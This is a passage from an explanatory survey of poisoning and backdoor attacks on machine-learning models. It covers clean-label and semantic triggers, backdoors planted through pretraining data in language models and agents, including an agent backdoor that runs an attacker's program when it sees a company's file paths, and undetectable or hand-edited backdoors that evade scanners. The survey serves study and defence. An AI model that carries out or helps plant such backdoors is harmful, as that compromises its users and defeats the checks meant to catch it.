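Despite this difference, Shafahi and colleagues write that the target gains a "backdoor" into the other class, and Geiping and colleagues describe their attack as a backdoor that only one image triggers. This use of the word is too broad, because if a whole image can be its own trigger, every targeted attack is a backdoor. It is more useful to reserve "trigger" for something that can move from one input to another, such as a sticker or a token.

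### Clean labels

Whether a poisoning attack uses a trigger is independent of whether it needs false labels. BadNets uses both, and Poison Frogs and Witches' Brew use neither, but *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) describes a backdoor that an attacker can plant in image-recognition networks without changing any labels. Vassilev and colleagues also report clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. The assumption that attackers can't choose the labels is realistic there, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform, but antivirus programs decide whether to label it malicious.

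Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant. Suppose the attacker adds three legitimate messages that contain the token and score 1, 2 and 3. The filter already sorts them correctly with *c* = 0, so training on them doesn't change *c*. The attacker needs legitimate messages that the filter would otherwise get wrong, such as a receipt so full of sales language that it scores 9. *c* has to rise to 4 for the filter to sort that receipt correctly. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than ordinary backdoors do. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark that Geiping and colleagues used, which allows only faint changes to 1% of the images, a clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1% of trials on average, compared with about 30% for the simplest version of Witches' Brew.

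All three effects are possible with or without control of the labels:

| Effect | Attacker chooses the labels | Attacker does not choose the labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General loss of accuracy | False "legitimate" messages in the mail filter | Fowl and colleagues' perturbed images |
| Errors on chosen, unaltered inputs | Target image added with a false label | Poison Frogs, Witches' Brew |
| Errors on any input with a trigger | BadNets, the three messages with the token | Backdoors in malware detectors |

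### Whole groups and natural features

Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which target a group of inputs instead of a single one. The attacker chooses the group by a few shared features, or by finding inputs that the model represents similarly, and then poisons examples from it, often by flipping their labels. The model then also makes errors on other members of the group, including ones the attacker has never seen. The attacker needs only a small number of poisoned examples, though larger groups require more.

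Vassilev and colleagues class this as targeted poisoning, since nobody alters the inputs that the model gets wrong. But it resembles a backdoor, because the errors occur on any input with a certain property. The formal definition in *BadNets* would allow that reading, since it represents the trigger as a function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, and group membership is such a function.

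In a variant of the mail filter example, *t* marks the name of a shop whose newsletters score 3, and the training data include none of these newsletters. A rival sends out annoying messages that mention the shop and score 2, and recipients mark them as spam. Flagging these messages requires 2 − *c* > 5, so *c* must be below −3. With *c* = −4, the shop's next newsletter scores 3 + 4 = 7 and goes to the spam folder. The rival exploits the same weight as the spammer with the rare token, but here the victim puts the word in its own mail.

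One way to decide such cases is to remove the property from an input without changing the right answer. If the error goes away, the property was a trigger. The newsletter is still legitimate mail without the shop's name, and the filter would deliver it, so the name is a trigger even though no attacker touched the newsletter. But if someone poisons a loan model against applicants under 25, changing an applicant's age produces a different application, which may deserve a different decision. That attack is better described as targeted poisoning of a group. The test leaves some cases open because people can disagree about whether the right answer has changed.

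A backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature, like the shop's name, is called a semantic backdoor. Cinà and colleagues list "semantical" triggers as a separate type, alongside fixed patches and patterns spread across a whole image. Vassilev and colleagues mention face recognition systems that researchers poisoned so that sunglasses or earrings acted as the trigger. Sunglasses pass the removal test because taking them off doesn't change who someone is. An attacker can wear them to be misidentified, but someone who wears them only for the sun can also set off the backdoor, even though nobody tampered with the input.

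The trigger may even be missing from the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a backdoor pattern as something the attacker adds both to the poisoned examples and to later inputs. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an exception. Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) used gradients to construct training text that taught a language model its response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training data.

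A mail filter can have a crude backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. Suppose the filter treats every word outside its dictionary as the same token. An attacker can then poison the training data with "qzx7" and later use "vbk2" as the trigger. This is still a backdoor, because the planted behaviour appears only when the trigger is present, but a defender who searches the training data for "vbk2" will find nothing.

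### Who has to supply the trigger

Vassilev and colleagues single out backdoors as the attacks for which an attacker must control both the training data and the later inputs. But control of the training data is not always necessary, since they write in the same report that attackers can also plant backdoors through a model's source code. An attacker who can write to the weights directly does not need to control the training data either.

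The second half does not hold when innocent users supply the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, designed an attack that relies on this. They trained language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by running commands on the user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's web address.

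They compared two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to hide somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. People who work on that company's machines type such paths all the time, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after planting the poison.

The ordinary file paths worked far better as triggers than the rare string. Hu and colleagues gave the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, 32 tries at each request. It ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests that contained a company path, and for 10.5% of those with the rare string. The paths in these tests did not appear in the poison, so the model had generalised from other paths with the same company name. Without a trigger, it never ran the command on a standard set of tasks, and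 ran it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string tasks with the string removed. The success rates for a single try would be lower, but Hu and colleagues argue that an agent in real use will meet the trigger many times.

A backdoor therefore requires the trigger to be in the input, but someone other than the attacker can put it there. Controlling the input matters to an attacker who wants to choose when the backdoor activates, such as someone who needs a face scanner to misidentify them at a particular time. It matters much less to an attacker who can wait for someone at a targeted company to ask the model for help with a file.

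### Triggered and triggerless attacks on language models

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested attacks with and without triggers side by side. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with between 604 million and 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, as a developer would, and checked which attacks had survived.

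Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt, which may contain private information, and one made it comply with harmful requests. The fourth, called belief manipulation, had no trigger. The researchers planted conversations that favoured one product over a rival or stated a falsehood, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Everest. They then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to its opposite when asked about the same pair in new words.

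The gibberish attack survived fine-tuning almost completely. Some of the fine-tuned models produced gibberish for every prompt with the trigger and behaved like unpoisoned models on other prompts. A poisoning rate of 0.001% was enough for this attack to persist. The prompt-repeating and belief manipulation attacks also survived, but the attack on harmful requests had no measurable effect on safety after fine-tuning. Having a trigger was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack to survive. The comparison is rough because the attacks also differed in the behavior they aimed to produce, and making one answer more likely is a milder effect than producing gibberish.

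Later studies of the two types found opposite trends with model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the triggerless attack with the kind of text people could post as comments on web pages. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. With company paths as the trigger, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' backdoor after clean fine-tuning rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The two studies used different training recipes and measures of success, so the trigger may not be the reason for the contrast.

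Researchers long described the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer, since they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this assumption with Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

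With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

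The mail filter suggests one reason why clean data might dilute a backdoor so little. Suppose we add 297 legitimate messages to the filter's original three, and the new ones average 2 and don't contain the token. The attacker's three messages with the token still force *c* to be at least 4, and no amount of clean mail without the token would change *c*. Without the token, the same three messages would now raise the threshold from 5 to only 5.03, instead of 6.5. Neural networks don't separate inputs with and without a trigger this neatly. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They suggest that larger models may also offset the dilution by learning from fewer examples.

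The near-constant number of poisoned documents applies to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, and it may not hold for triggerless attacks. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment posted on a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a model's training data. Using the figure of 250 documents, they calculate that an attacker would have to post on between 100,000 and a million pages to plant a backdoor. In their own experiments on triggerless bias, they varied the poison only as a percentage of the training text, so it is still unknown how many comments it would take to bias a large model for or against a car brand.

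## Backdoor triggers and adversarial inputs

A backdoor attack can look exactly like evasion at inference time, and *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes backdoors as falling between data poisoning and evasion. Researchers have suggested several ways to tell a trigger from an adversarial input.

### Patterns that work on any input

According to Goldblum and colleagues, backdoor triggers differ from adversarial inputs mainly in being "input- and model-agnostic". The same trigger causes errors on any input in any model trained on the poisoned data, while an evasion attacker usually has to work out a new change for each input.

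Goldblum and colleagues concede that evasion attacks can in principle cover many inputs and carry over to other models, but they consider such attacks less effective. Some are very effective, though. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most natural photographs. One can write the search as ordinary evasion, except that one change δ has to serve for all inputs:

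maximise Σ L(F_Θ(x_i + δ), z_i) over all δ in S

Adversarial patterns can fool a model whose weights Θ are fixed and unpoisoned. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that patterns with at most 4% of the image's magnitude fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more. Patterns computed for one network also worked well on others.

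Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, did the same with text. They searched for short strings of tokens that produce a chosen output when added to any input. In one test, they used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. On pairs where it does follow, the added string cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Another string made a reading-comprehension model give the same violent answer to 72% of "why" questions. The strings also worked on models other than the one used to find them. Wallace and colleagues call the strings "triggers", although these models contain no backdoor.

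Some backdoors have no fixed pattern. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) generated a random patch for each image and placed it randomly within a permitted area. In a second version, they trained a small network to generate the patches and trained the victim model alongside it, so the triggers suited that model. Both versions succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 92%. Using one pattern that works on nearly every input is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an attack to be a backdoor.

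### The counterfactual test

A more reliable difference is that a planted trigger depends on someone having interfered with the model, while a universal perturbation does not. This suggests a counterfactual test: would the pattern work on the same model trained without interference? Let success(Θ) be the share of inputs on which the pattern gets the attacker's result from a model with weights Θ. Let Θ₀ be the weights that the same training would have produced without the attacker. Then

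effect of the interference = success(Θ) − success(Θ₀)

If a pattern's success rate is high on both the suspect model and a clean one, the attack is evasion. If it is high only on the suspect model, the pattern relies on something planted. For example, adding the token "qzx7" gets spam messages scoring 7, 8 and 9 past the backdoored mail filter. A filter trained without the attacker's three messages gives the token a weight of 0 and blocks all three spam messages. Rewording a message to lower its score from 7 to 4 gets it past either filter, so that attack is evasion.

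*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoored model as one trained for two tasks at once, its main task and another that the attacker has injected. A universal perturbation, by contrast, exploits a model that has learned only the main task.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on Swedish traffic signs, where the sticker reduced the backdoored network's accuracy much more than that of a clean network fine-tuned in the same way.

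An attack can also be partly a backdoor and partly evasion. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, a backdoor attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. Such a trigger could fool even a clean model some of the time. If it worked on 30% of inputs before poisoning and 95% after, the planted backdoor would account for 65 percentage points and evasion for the other 30.

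Training also involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two honest runs give somewhat different models. A fair test compares averages over several runs. The tester also has to draw the random numbers, because an attacker can exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by manipulating the randomness alone, even if the client can verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm.

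### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoor-like weaknesses in 56 models downloaded from the internet, all trained normally on clean data. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to be assigned to a single wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test samples.

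They call these weaknesses natural backdoors, and their definition covers planted ones too. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- It is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Some transformation makes it assign most inputs of a class, or of all classes, to a chosen wrong class.
- A person would still classify the transformed inputs correctly.

The definition does not depend on how the model got its weights. Tao, Wang and colleagues defend this by analogy with software, where a security hole is equally dangerous whether a programmer left it by accident or on purpose. They distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations because a natural backdoor can be a visible patch with a chosen target class, while universal perturbations have to be imperceptible and need not lead to any particular wrong class.

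*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies language models for code, distinguishes natural backdoors from universal perturbations differently. It describes natural backdoors as meaningful features of the code, such as variable names, that the model has learned to use as shortcuts, and universal perturbations as noise added from outside. This distinction concerns where the weakness comes from, but an attacker exploiting a natural backdoor still has to put the right name into the code.

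The software analogy makes sense for someone who has to patch a model. Tao, Wang and colleagues could remove the weaknesses they studied by retraining models on inputs that contained the natural triggers, which reduced accuracy by less than 2%. But the analogy leaves out where the weakness came from, which matters when something has gone wrong. A planted backdoor means that a supplier or data source is untrustworthy and may have planted others, whereas a natural one mostly reflects what happened to be in the dataset. If backdoors are planted by definition, a "natural backdoor" is not a backdoor, and exploiting it is an evasion attack.

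### What an inspector can find out

The counterfactual test needs a second model, which the people who most want to run the test rarely have. From 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from outside suppliers and see little or none of the training data. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes the inspector has even less access, with only a few clean samples and the ability to run the model. To compute Θ₀, an inspector would need the data, the training procedure, enough computing power and knowledge of which parts the attacker had tampered with.

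Inspectors therefore look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. The TrojAI teams had most success with trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that makes the model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, a well-known example, finds the smallest change that pushes inputs into each class and flags any class for which that change is unusually small compared with the others. This resembles the search for a universal perturbation, but it relies on planted triggers being smaller than natural ones. That assumption is doubtful, because the natural patch covered only 0.9% of the picture, while the planted trigger that Tao, Wang and colleagues compared it with covered 4.6%.

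Such a pattern is a real weakness, but a scanner's finding it does not alone show that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues write that natural trojans blur "the line between a flawed model and a maliciously attacked one".

A scanner can also miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes a construction that uses cryptography to make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one. Whoever holds a secret key can change any input slightly and get it misclassified. For an input of *d* numbers, the change has a size of about *d*^ε for some small ε, compared with about √*d* for naturally occurring adversarial examples. With a million numbers and ε = 0.1, these sizes are roughly 4 and 1,000.

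This backdoor could also be distinguished from a natural weakness by who can exploit it, since anyone can search for a natural weakness but only the key's holder can use the backdoor. That distinction doesn't hold for ordinary backdoors. Goldblum and colleagues describe work in which researchers built several working triggers for a backdoored model without knowing the original one.

A client who pays others to train a model can approximate the counterfactual test during training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, split the training into short stretches and sent some of them to several cloud providers. Honest providers should return similar models, while a provider that is also training a backdoor should return a different one. The stretches have to be short because random differences between honest runs grow over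 time. When half the providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them.

The method assumes that malicious providers do not collude. Because it compares providers with each other, it would also miss poison already in the client's dataset, since every honest provider would train on it.

### Triggers and ordinary features

Having the training data is also not enough to tell whether an attacker planted a trigger. In the earlier example of a clean-label backdoor, an attacker plants a correctly labelled receipt that contains "qzx7". If a real shop had sent the same receipt, with "qzx7" as its order code, the dataset and the filter would be identical, and any spammer who learned the code could still use it.

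Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that in general nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples instead of a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. The trained network then tended to classify any picture with a hat added as a cat. The pictures looked plausible, and a dataset could easily contain cats in hats by chance. In another, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a network classify it as "tennis ball".

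Every method for finding poisoned examples therefore has to assume something. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure strength, they let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* training examples have that feature. The output here is how strongly the model favours the example's given label. The feature's strength is

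*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or how much one more example helps. If the attacker plants *p* examples, a successful backdoor means that *g*(0) is low and *g*(*p*) is high, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. The difference *g*(*p*) − *g*(0) is essentially the counterfactual test applied to the data. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to pass over it.

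To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks for each attack, most of them on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They used the results to score how likely each image was to carry the trigger, removed the highest-scoring 10% (20% in one case) and trained again. Across eight attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from between 10.67% and 75.58% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An older method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help the model on clean data, did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71.27% against one.

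The assumption at first failed for an attack that poisoned 5% of the images, because random halves of the dataset contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The same happens in the mail filter if all the attacker's messages score 9. The first message raises the token's weight from 0 to 4 and the second adds nothing, so *s*(0) is large and *s*(1) is zero. Training on random 30% samples instead of halves solved the problem.

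This method finds the examples that a feature depends on, but not who supplied them. Deleting every photograph of a tennis ball would presumably remove the tennis-ball weakness too. Calling the hat a backdoor and the tennis ball a natural feature requires knowing where the pictures came from.

### Changing the input and the model together

An attacker can also optimise the input and the model at the same time. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write this as a single problem. In simplified form, for an input *x* and a wrong label *t* that the attacker wants, it is

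minimise L(F_Θ(x′), t) over all x′ in S_x and all Θ in S_Θ

S_x contains the inputs that still look like *x*, and S_Θ contains the weights that leave the model's behaviour on other inputs almost unchanged. The attack is evasion if S_Θ contains only the original weights, triggerless poisoning if S_x contains only the original input, and a backdoor attack if the same change has to work for many inputs and the target *t* is always the same.

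The attacker can thus accept a more suspicious-looking input or more disruption to the model's other predictions. Pang and colleagues alternate between improving the input with the weights fixed and adjusting the weights with the input fixed.

In the mail filter, the two kinds of change simply add up, as in the earlier case of the spammer who planted three false examples and then had to replace only one word:

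| | Clean filter, threshold 5 | Poisoned filter, threshold 6.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message, score 7 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reworded message, score 6 | Blocked | Delivered |

Pang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs and poisoned models reinforce each other in neural networks, so using both achieves much more than the sum of their separate effects. They also found that a combined attack can get around defences built for only one of the two, including adversarial training.

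The table also shows that the counterfactual test alone cannot establish a backdoor. The reworded message gets through only on the poisoned filter, as a message with a trigger would, but this filter has no backdoor, because it delivers any spam that scores 6, whoever sends it. One also has to check that the model behaves normally when the pattern is absent.

### Robustness to evasion and to backdoors

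Since a trigger is a change to the input, one might expect a model that resists adversarial inputs to resist triggers as well. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found the opposite. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class they wanted the network to predict, and left the labels correct. They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed versions of its examples:

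| Dataset and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under evasion | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

Even a one-pixel trigger worked 57% of the time on the adversarially trained MNIST network, compared with 12.2% on the ordinary one.

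Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns and rely on conspicuous ones, such as a sticker that always appears with the same label. In the mail filter, correctly labelled messages plant a backdoor only if the filter would otherwise misclassify them, which suggests a further reason. A network that can no longer use faint patterns misclassifies more of its training images, so it has more errors that it can correct by relying on the sticker.

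According to the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020), the experiments show that robust models use different features, and so pick up triggers that are consistent with the class, more than they show a general trade-off. If so, the effect should be weaker or absent when the poisoned examples have false labels. Adversarial training did defeat a backdoor on MNIST in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), where an X-shaped trigger succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. As the share of poisoned examples grew, the adversarially trained network's error on its training data rose from 2% to 33%, apparently because it could not fit those examples.

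Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, call Weng and colleagues' finding incomplete because it depends on the kind and size of perturbation used in training. They tested a small checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10. When the training perturbations changed each colour value by up to 12 on a scale of 255, the backdoor still succeeded every time. At 16, it almost never succeeded, but accuracy on clean images was down to about 70%.

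Perturbations that moved pixels worked much better than those that changed their colours. They cut the patch's success rate from 100% to 3.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Random distortions that reduced accuracy by about as much left the success rate at 44.98%. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving the pixels breaks up the patch, so the network never learns to rely on it.

The results were reversed for a trigger that blended a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image. Small colour changes reduced its success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while moving pixels did not help much. Training with both kinds of perturbation lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%.

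In the comparison of separate perturbations, the patch attacks used correct labels and the whole-image attacks used false ones. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between the explanation from Gao and colleagues and the one in the meta-review, and both may be right.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that several studies found that models hardened against some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, adversarial training made three types of network much more robust to evasion on CIFAR-10 but did not reduce the success of the Grond backdoor. Grond's trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, so adversarial training should be well suited to stopping it.

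## Corrupting data and corrupting the model

An attacker can put a backdoor into a model by poisoning its training data, or by tampering with the model itself if they have access to it. Researchers usually call the second method model poisoning, but they use the term for three different things.

### Three uses of "model poisoning"

In one sense, model poisoning means directly overwriting a model's weights or changing the code that trains it. Vassilev and colleagues first describe it as an attempt to modify a trained model directly, and their glossary also uses the term for changes to the training process.

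The term "model poisoning" can also refer to malicious updates in federated learning, where a dishonest participant sends the server an update that harms the shared model. Most published attacks with that name are of this kind.

Model poisoning can also mean supplying a compromised model. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) pointed out in *Neural Trojans* that a vendor could hide malicious behaviour in a ready-trained network, and customers could not know how the vendor had trained it.

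These meanings overlap because supplying a model is a way to reach the victim, while altering weights and sending updates are ways to change a model. For example, a vendor could supply a customer with a model it had compromised by editing the weights by hand or by training the network on poisoned data.

The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues gives model poisoning three codes, for attacks that make a model useless, attacks that make it produce the errors an attacker wants, and attacks through suppliers. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, that these are one attack under three codes. They sort attacks by technique instead, with one entry for model poisoning and one for data poisoning. But their scheme places backdoors inconsistently. They match both of the NIST report's backdoor entries to data poisoning, while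 they match a single backdoor technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to both data poisoning and model poisoning.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses "model poisoning" to refer to attacks on supplied models. Article 15(5) covers the cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which it describes as an attempt to manipulate the training data, and model poisoning, which it describes as an attempt to manipulate "pre-trained components used in training".

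This covers a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it. Read literally, it does not cover a malicious update in federated learning, an intruder who overwrites the weights after training, or a downloaded model that the company uses without further training. The Act probably still requires protection in these cases, because the same paragraph begins with a general duty to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's outputs or performance. The list of specific attacks only describes some of what that protection must include.

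The paragraph mentions adversarial examples and "model evasion" but not backdoors, so a developer would have to classify a backdoor by how it got into the system.

The requirement does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product laws in Annex I. The amendment also treats a system as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products.

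Technical standards could eventually make the term more precise, but the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development.

### Two routes to the same backdoor

The toy mail filter with a backdoor flags a message as spam when

score − *c* × *t* > 5

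where *t* is 1 if the message contains the token "qzx7" and 0 if it does not. Earlier, an attacker raised *c* from 0 to 4 by adding three spam messages with the token and the label "legitimate" to the training data. Someone with access to the file that stores the filter's weights can simply open it and replace the 0 with a 4. This creates exactly the same backdoor.

The two filters contain the same numbers, so no test of the filter can show which method the attacker used. The term "backdoor" describes what the filter does, regardless of how *c* became 4.

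Both routes can also cause errors without a trigger:

| | Through the training data | Through the stored weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor | Three spam messages with the token, labelled "legitimate" | *c* changed from 0 to 4 |
| Triggerless poisoning | Three spam messages without the token, labelled "legitimate" | Legitimate average changed from 2 to 5 |

Retraining on the same dataset removes the backdoor if the attacker edited the file, because the dataset is clean and retraining sets *c* back to 0. It doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the data, since the three messages are still in the dataset and bring the backdoor back.

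Editing the file also gives the attacker more freedom. In the earlier example, training couldn't fit all the examples because one correctly labelled spam message contained the token and had a score of 6. An attacker with access to the file can write 4 anyway and accept that the filter will misclassify one training message.

### Retraining a finished model

In a neural network, an attacker can't just look up the right weight and change it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, solved this by retraining part of a finished network. Their attack, often called TrojanNN, requires a copy of the network but not its original training data. It has three steps:

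1. **Make a trigger.** The attacker picks a shape, such as a small logo, and looks for a neuron inside the network that responds strongly to the pixels in that area. Gradient descent then adjusts the logo's colours to excite the neuron as much as possible. In one illustration, this raised the neuron's value from 0.1 to 10.
2. **Make substitute training data.** For each person a face recognition network knows, the attacker starts with an average of unrelated faces and adjusts it until the network confidently identifies it as that person. The resulting images usually look nothing like the person, but they work as training examples.
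3. **Retrain the later layers.** The attacker trains the network to identify each substitute image correctly without the logo, and as one chosen person with it. This strengthens the link between the excited neuron and the chosen person, and weakens other links to compensate.

They attacked five networks, one each for recognising faces, recognising speech, estimating age, judging the attitude of sentences and steering a car. The attack increased errors on the original test data by 2.35 percentage points on average. When the trigger was added to the input, the networks gave the attacker's chosen output for 96.58% of the original data and 97.15% of data from other sources. The attack took minutes to hours, while training the original networks could take weeks or months.

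TrojanNN's first step closely resembles evasion, since it uses gradients to fit a pattern to an unmodified network. But when Liu and colleagues tried to make the pattern excite the chosen output directly, the attack worked very poorly. Retraining the network with an arbitrary logo as the trigger also hardly worked. TrojanNN depends on changing the network, so it is a backdoor attack by the counterfactual test, though it chooses its trigger to suit the network.

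TrojanNN is harder to classify because it trains the network on poisoned examples, as in data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as model poisoning, which is the better label because the attacker makes the examples and does the retraining, and no one else's dataset contains them. Checking the original training data would therefore not help a defender, who would have to prevent the altered network from replacing the original.

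### Editing weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors without training the network on poisoned examples. They found neurons that responded differently when the trigger was present, then changed the weights to amplify that difference and carry it through the network to the chosen output. They also adjusted other parameters to keep ordinary inputs from setting off the same response.

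The backdoors worked more than 96% of the time across four datasets and four network designs. They also got past many defences meant to detect or remove backdoors. Hong and colleagues attribute this to direct editing, which lets an attacker adjust the weights to avoid the signs that a particular defence checks for. A defence that performs well against backdoors learned from poisoned data may therefore fail against one written directly into the weights.

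An attacker might also change the weights while the model is running. Rowhammer, which Kiribuchi and colleagues list as a separate attack, flips bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attacker needs a program running on the same machine. If the flipped bits belong to a model's weights, the effect is the same as editing the stored file, except that reloading a clean copy undoes it.

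An attack that changes a model already in use is model poisoning carried out unusually late. Definitions that restrict poisoning to the training stage exclude it, but "evasion" would be a worse name, because the attack changes the model and leaves the inputs unaltered.

### Attacks on the order, the code and the architecture

Some attacks change neither the stored data nor the finished weights directly. The training formula helps place them. Training looks for the weights Θ that minimise

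Σ L(F_Θ(x_i), z_i)

Data poisoning changes the inputs x_i or the labels z_i, and editing the weights changes Θ. An attacker could also change the loss L, the design of the network F, or the order in which the procedure uses the examples.

The order shouldn't matter to a sum. But engineers usually save time by calculating the gradient on a few examples at a time and updating the weights after each batch, and then the order does matter. Suppose the toy filter learns its legitimate average *m* from one message at a time, and each step moves *m* halfway to that message's score. It starts at 0 and sees each of its three legitimate messages once:

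| Order of scores | *m* after each step | Threshold, with a spam average of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 | 5.06 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.75, 1.375 | 4.69 |

A spam message that scores 5 gets through in the first case but not in the second, although the data are the same.

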